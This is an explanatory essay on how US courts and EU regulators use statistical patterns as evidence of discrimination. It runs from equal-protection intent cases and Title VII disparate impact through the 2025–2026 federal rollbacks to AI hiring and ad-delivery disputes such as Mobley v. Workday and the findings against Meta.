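Investigators rarely find a written admission of discrimination, such as an email, so US courts have had to decide when a pattern of outcomes can serve as evidence instead. This depends on the law behind the claim. A plaintiff who claims that a government violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection must prove a discriminatory purpose. Some civil rights statutes also allow claims based on discriminatory effects, but since 2025 the federal government has been trying to narrow or abolish such claims.

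### From numbers to purpose

In a few cases, the pattern alone was almost enough to show intent. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco required permission from its supervisors to run a laundry in a wooden building. The supervisors refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of about 80 non-Chinese applicants. In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), Alabama had changed the boundary of Tuskegee from a square to a 28-sided figure. The change removed all but four or five of the city's roughly 400 Black voters and no white voters. The Supreme Court held that these facts, if proved, would establish a racial purpose.

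An innocent process would almost never produce either pattern. Both resemble the lending cutoff that follows a racial boundary but not risk. Most disparities are much less striking. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another.

A year later, in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.*, the Court listed the kinds of circumstantial evidence that can reveal a purpose. A mostly white suburb of Chicago had refused to rezone land for subsidised housing. The list was written for public bodies, but it can be applied to an algorithm:

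| Evidence | Example for a lending algorithm | Can a black-box audit find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Approval rates differ by race | Yes |
| Historical background | The lender once refused to serve a Black neighbourhood | No, but public records may |
| Sequence of events | The rule changed a week after a dispute about that neighbourhood | Only the date of the change |
| Departure from normal procedure | Managers skipped the usual review | No |
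| Departure from normal criteria | The lender chose a model that failed its own accuracy standard | Rarely |
| Statements and minutes | An email explains why someone listed the postcodes | No |

The Supreme Court found no discriminatory purpose in Arlington Heights's refusal to rezone land, partly because the village had zoned the land for single-family houses long before and had followed its usual procedures. But an appeals court later held that the refusal might violate the Fair Housing Act through its effect alone.

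In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Massachusetts gave veterans preference for public jobs, and more than 98 percent of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney got the second-highest score in one examination but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. The legislators must have known that the preference would hurt women, but the Court still upheld it.

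The lender that knew how its postcode rule affected Black applicants, and kept the rule to avoid the trouble of changing it, would have acted "in spite of" that effect. Knowledge alone is therefore not enough to prove purpose, but evidence that a disparity continued after someone reported it can help to prove it.

### How large a disparity has to be

Courts rely more heavily on statistics when the government accuses an employer of a "pattern or practice" of intentional discrimination under Title VII. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a trucking company employed 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. The company had hired all eight Black drivers after the lawsuit began. The government also presented more than 40 specific accounts of discrimination, which made the numbers harder to dismiss as chance.

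In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court said that gross statistical disparities could sometimes be enough for an initial case of intentional discrimination, which the employer could then try to rebut. Hazelwood, in the suburbs of St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers over two school years, 15 of them Black. The size of the disparity depended on which teachers counted as the available labour market.

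The calculation compares this number with the number expected from the local supply of teachers:

Z = (expected − observed) / √[n × p × (1 − p)]

Here n is the number hired and p is the share of Black teachers in the labour market.

| Labour market | Share of Black teachers | Expected hires | Standard deviations below expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| County and city | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 |
| County only | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 |

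In Hazelwood School District v. United States, the Supreme Court treated a difference of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. The district's shortfall of Black teachers was far too large to be chance if the comparison labor market included the city of St. Louis, but fell below the threshold if it didn't. The district argued for leaving the city out because St. Louis had been making special efforts to keep its own teaching staff half Black. The Court sent the case back to the lower court to decide which comparison was right.

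An auditor working from hiring records also has to choose whether to compare hires with everyone who applied, everyone qualified or everyone living nearby. Sending matched pairs of applications avoids this choice because both versions go to the same employer.

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court rejected a discrimination claim based on a sophisticated statistical analysis. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After controlling for 39 non-racial factors, the study found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Court assumed that the study was valid but held, by five votes to four, that it did not show that anyone in McCleskey's own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

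The majority reasoned that a different jury decides each case and weighs many different factors. That objection seems weaker for a single screening model that applies the same weights to every applicant. But it still applies when an auditor pools decisions by many employers and accuses one of them.

### Claims based on effects

Title VII's disparate-impact claim comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for better jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to performance in those jobs, and both excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII even without discriminatory intent.

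In 1989 the Court made these claims harder to win. Congress partly reversed that decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which sets out three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that serves its needs with less impact.

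For the screening tool that passed 100 of 200 men and 35 of 100 women, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the women have good evidence for the first step of their case. The employer might answer that the tool's scores predict job performance. The women could then offer a model that predicts performance equally well but passes 48 percent of men and 44 percent of women. If the employer refuses to use that model, the women should win.

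If the tool's parts could not be separated for analysis, the women would not have to identify which feature created the gap, because the 1991 Act lets a court treat the whole decision process as one practice. This helps when the process is a neural network, but less so when an employer can easily separate the software's recommendation from a recruiter's decision.

A plaintiff who proves only disparate impact under Title VII can get back pay and a change to the practice, but compensatory and punitive damages require proof of intentional discrimination.

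### The federal changes of 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the order directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so later changes addressed particular rules and interpretations.

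The first was a Justice Department rule of December 2025 on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Department removed provisions on disparate impact from its regulations, reasoning that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court had already held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs could not sue to enforce such provisions, so the rule mainly limited the government's own enforcement.

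#### Detecting intent through impact

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that a practice should create liability only if its effects, together with the circumstances, make intentional discrimination significantly likely. Its lawyers worry that employers who fear lawsuits over statistics will start making decisions by race, and they want to use disparate impact only to "smoke out" hidden intent.

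The opinion's reading of each of the three steps favours employers. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, and to allege facts supporting this when they file. Employers would only need to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and educational requirements would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. Any alternative would have to work as well and cost no more, and a reasonable dispute about either would favour the employer.

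The last requirement makes some sense as a test of intent, because business need cannot explain why an employer refused a free and equally good alternative. But inertia might explain the refusal, and if the alternative costs slightly more, refusing it is weak evidence of purpose even when the harm to applicants is large.

*Griggs* itself is a harder problem for the Office of Legal Counsel, because the Supreme Court held Duke Power liable despite a finding that the company had not discriminated intentionally. The Office replies that there was still a serious risk of intent, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the new test on the day Title VII took effect. That suspicion is reasonable, but the Court did not give it as the reason for imposing liability.

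The low standard for business necessity is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, in which Congress wrote that it was restoring the concept as it stood in *Griggs* and other decisions before 1989. The Office relies instead on more recent rulings, especially *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. That decision makes a similar limit on Title VII more likely, but it concerned a different statute.

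The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and it leaves out claims about age. Kim and Eisler note that a later administration could overrule it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC's proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines went to the White House for review. Job applicants can still sue employers for disparate impact under Title VII. They must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they can sue even if the agency refuses to pursue it.

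#### The credit rule

The change that most directly affects private companies is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's amendment to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The amendment took effect on 21 July 2026. For decades, the regulation had recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be illegal because of its impact. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the amendment removes this test. The regulation still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of that characteristic.

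The three lenders with the same postcode rule show what this changes:

| Law | Chose the postcodes to exclude Black borrowers | Knew of the disparity and tolerated it | Learned the proxy unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B before the change | Illegal | Illegal unless justified | Illegal unless justified |
| Regulation B since July 2026 | Illegal | Probably legal | Legal |
| Fair Housing Act, for home loans | Illegal | Illegal unless justified | Illegal unless justified |

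An auditor who can only query the lenders cannot tell them apart. This mattered less under the old rule, because evidence of a disparity could start a claim against any of them. Under the new rule, that evidence is useful mainly as a reason to look for internal records. Because the new rule uses the word "applied," it should still cover a manager who discovers that the software learned a proxy and keeps it to exclude Black borrowers.

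The Fair Housing Act row is based on *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision that an agency cannot overturn. State lending laws may also allow claims based on effects.

Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposed rule, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another advocacy group and two companies filed the first in Washington, DC, in May 2026. Their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent practice by Congress, regulators and courts.

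Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) describes how both sides also rely on the wording of the statute. The Bureau says the Act lacks the language about effects that courts have found in other statutes, and that regulators originally had to rely on its legislative history. The plaintiffs reply that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, which they consider the same kind of language the Supreme Court interpreted in *Griggs*.

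The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, so lenders now operate under it. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments run until 12 January 2027 and that the losing side will probably appeal. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the second lawsuit in federal court in Boston on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

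A victory might not help people whom lenders reject in the meantime, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. A borrower can still argue that the statute itself bans unjustified effects, but a lender could use this protection as a defence.

### A matched pair that exposed a rule

The clearest audit evidence in a US hiring case came from an applicant. According to the EEOC, the online tutoring company iTutorGroup immediately rejected her when she applied with her real date of birth, then offered her an interview when she sent an otherwise identical application with a more recent date of birth.

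The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, as Kim and Eisler note. Because the software answered immediately, two applications that differed only in date of birth were much stronger evidence than they would have been with a human recruiter. A recruiter might have changed their mind or read the second application more carefully, so one pair would have proved little. A fixed age limit is also easier to attribute to a person's decision than a pattern a model learned.

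### Mobley v. Workday

Most AI hiring tools do not have such an obvious rule. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which sells recruitment software. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

Mobley's history gave him reason to suspect the software, but a single applicant sees only his own results. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint and let him try again. JD Supra's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* reports that, for intentional discrimination, the complaint did not adequately address whether Mobley had disclosed his protected traits to Workday or whether he was qualified for the jobs. It also reports that, for disparate impact, his own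 rejections did not show a broad disparity, and the complaint did not make clear which tool he was challenging or who was using it.

The amended complaint said more about his CV. It lists his graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, in 1995, so it carries signals of his race, sex and approximate age. (Karvonen and Marks found that language models favoured applicants with links to such colleges in their test, but they did not test Workday's tools.)

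#### What happened to the two kinds of claim

In July 2024 Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that she did not allow Mobley to amend them. She let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday had acted as an "agent" of the employers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights' *California Court Finds That HR Vendors Using Artificial Intelligence Can Be Liable* (2024).

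In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday a traditional part of their job, deciding which applicants to reject and which to interview. The law covers an agent who does this, whether the agent uses people or software. She was ruling on Mobley's allegations and had not yet examined evidence of what the software did.

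She supported this with a hypothetical in which a vendor deliberately sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be, even though the vendor had meant to exclude those applicants.

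In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim. She found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants, but HR Dive reports that she rejected this in March 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion three months later did not cover that law, so Workday can make little direct use of it against the age claims.

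Judge Lin issued her latest ruling on which claims can continue on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she allowed claims under California's employment law, even for applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans on procedural grounds, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

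She also kept a disability claim based on proxies, such as gaps in employment that might indicate illness. Workday says its technology considers only job qualifications and no protected traits, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). If true, that would answer the accusation that the software uses disability directly, but not the accusation about employment gaps, because a recruiter might well treat gaps as relevant to an applicant's qualifications.

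In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records.

#### The dispute over suing as a group

The plaintiffs have asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants, a request that *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reported in September. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined.

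Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the case involves three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. It says each customer decides whether to turn the features on and how to configure them, and the customer's own recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people in the age collective.

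If these facts are right, they seriously weaken a claim about one policy. An applicant the software never scored cannot have lost a job because of its score. Different configurations could also produce a disparity at one employer and none at another, as Bommasani and colleagues found with the positions pymetrics screened.

Workday also points out, less persuasively, that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications end that way, so the same outcomes could occur whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would measure how often each set of employers rejected similar applicants of different ages.

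That comparison may be hard to make. Workday says the data it handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. It also says the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. An expert might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates, with some error. Judge Lin will hear arguments on both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

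### Meta under US and European law

The experiments on ad delivery gave outsiders unusually good evidence that Facebook's own system had skewed ad audiences. In the United States, that evidence has not led to a judgment about Meta's intent. The Justice Department's 2022 case against Meta was its first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, but it settled before a court could rule on the evidence.

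In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in the District of Columbia's local court over college advertisements. Its complaint drew on Imana and colleagues' study of such advertisements. The District's Human Rights Act covers practices with a discriminatory effect, so the claim does not depend on the federal government's view of disparate impact.

An audit is especially useful at the start of such a case. When a defendant asks a US court to dismiss a complaint, the judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true and considers whether they support a plausible claim. A good experiment can supply those facts before the plaintiff has seen any internal documents. At trial, the plaintiff has to prove the facts, and the defendant can challenge the experiment's methods.

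European regulators have found against Meta without having to decide whether it intended to discriminate. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in how Facebook showed job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness had bought advertisements without targeting either sex, and about 97 percent of the people who saw one for a receptionist were women. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, also found indirect sex discrimination in how Meta delivered job advertisements.

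Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of their sex, does not require proof of a hostile motive either.

EU rules on the burden of proof also help people who cannot see inside a system. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer's pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less on average. The European Court of Justice held that the employer then had to show that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that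 a court could consider the employer's refusal to give any information.

These rules give an external audit more legal weight than it would have in a US case about intent, but they do not add to what the audit shows. The Dutch and French findings are therefore not evidence that anyone at Meta wanted women to see fewer mechanics' jobs. The findings also have limited force because neither body can impose them on Meta as a court could.

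### Whether algorithms make disparities easier to prove

Kim and Eisler argue that algorithms make discrimination easier to challenge, at least for disparate impact, because software is easier to test than a manager's judgement. Many legal scholars think algorithms make discrimination harder to challenge.

Their best example is *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), in which women tried to bring a class action covering about 1.5 million workers. Thousands of local managers had made their own decisions about pay and promotion, and the Supreme Court held that the women had not identified a common way the managers used that discretion. If one model had made those decisions, the women could have pointed to it as the common practice. Kim and Eisler cite the "unified policy" in *Mobley* as the kind of practice that was missing in *Wal-Mart*.

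They also see advantages for plaintiffs at the later steps. A manager can defend a decision as "holistic judgment", but a company that uses a model has to justify particular features and weights. If its own engineers cannot explain the model, the company may struggle to show that it is job-related. Plaintiffs can also propose a specific alternative, such as removing a feature or retraining the model on different data, and measure the result, which they could not do with a manager's judgment.

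This is persuasive for a single model that both sides can test, but less so for a whole hiring process, as Workday's defence shows. If three features, hundreds of configurations and thousands of recruiters all affect the outcome, the plaintiffs may face the same problem that defeated the women in *Wal-Mart*.

A company may also find the job-relatedness step easier than Kim and Eisler suggest. Barocas and Selbst argued that a model will usually pass if it accurately predicts something relevant to the job, since that is what its developers trained it to do. An employer could show this with validation data, without explaining how the model reaches its predictions. Pauline Kim made a similar criticism in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), calling existing doctrine "a poor fit" for decisions based on data. Almost any predictive model would pass under the Office of Legal Counsel's standard.

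Kim and Eisler accept that few plaintiffs have used the advantages they describe, and attribute this more to applicants' lack of information than to the law. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm assessed them, or which of several programs did. They know that they were rejected, but not how often applicants from other groups were. Claims Journal reports that experts give similar reasons for the small number of lawsuits, and add that suing over new technology is complex.

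A plaintiff needs data to show that a claim is plausible, but usually has to get past a motion to dismiss before the company must hand data over. Trade secrets can make this worse, and the Office of Legal Counsel would make it harder still by demanding specific facts about causation from the beginning.

Kim and Eisler propose three remedies:

- Courts would let testers sue after sending synthetic applications to an algorithm.
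- Employers, lenders and landlords would report the outcomes of algorithmic decisions by protected group.
- Regulators could demand overall results without having to obtain source code.

In the housing case *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue over false information about vacant apartments, although she had no intention of renting one. But she was a real person whom the agent had lied to. A fictitious applicant has no rights to violate, so courts might well decide that a researcher who invents one has suffered no injury.

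Reporting outcomes seems more practical, since large US employers already report the race and sex of their workforce. The reports would need rates for each job and each tool, because pooled figures can hide a disparity or create one. Some states are also extending the law. Illinois now makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees based on a protected class.

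Better detection would not settle the dispute over how a company may correct a disparity. Kim and Eisler point out that the Supreme Court has grown more hostile to racial classifications. A company that feared liability both for a disparity and for correcting it might choose not to measure its disparities.
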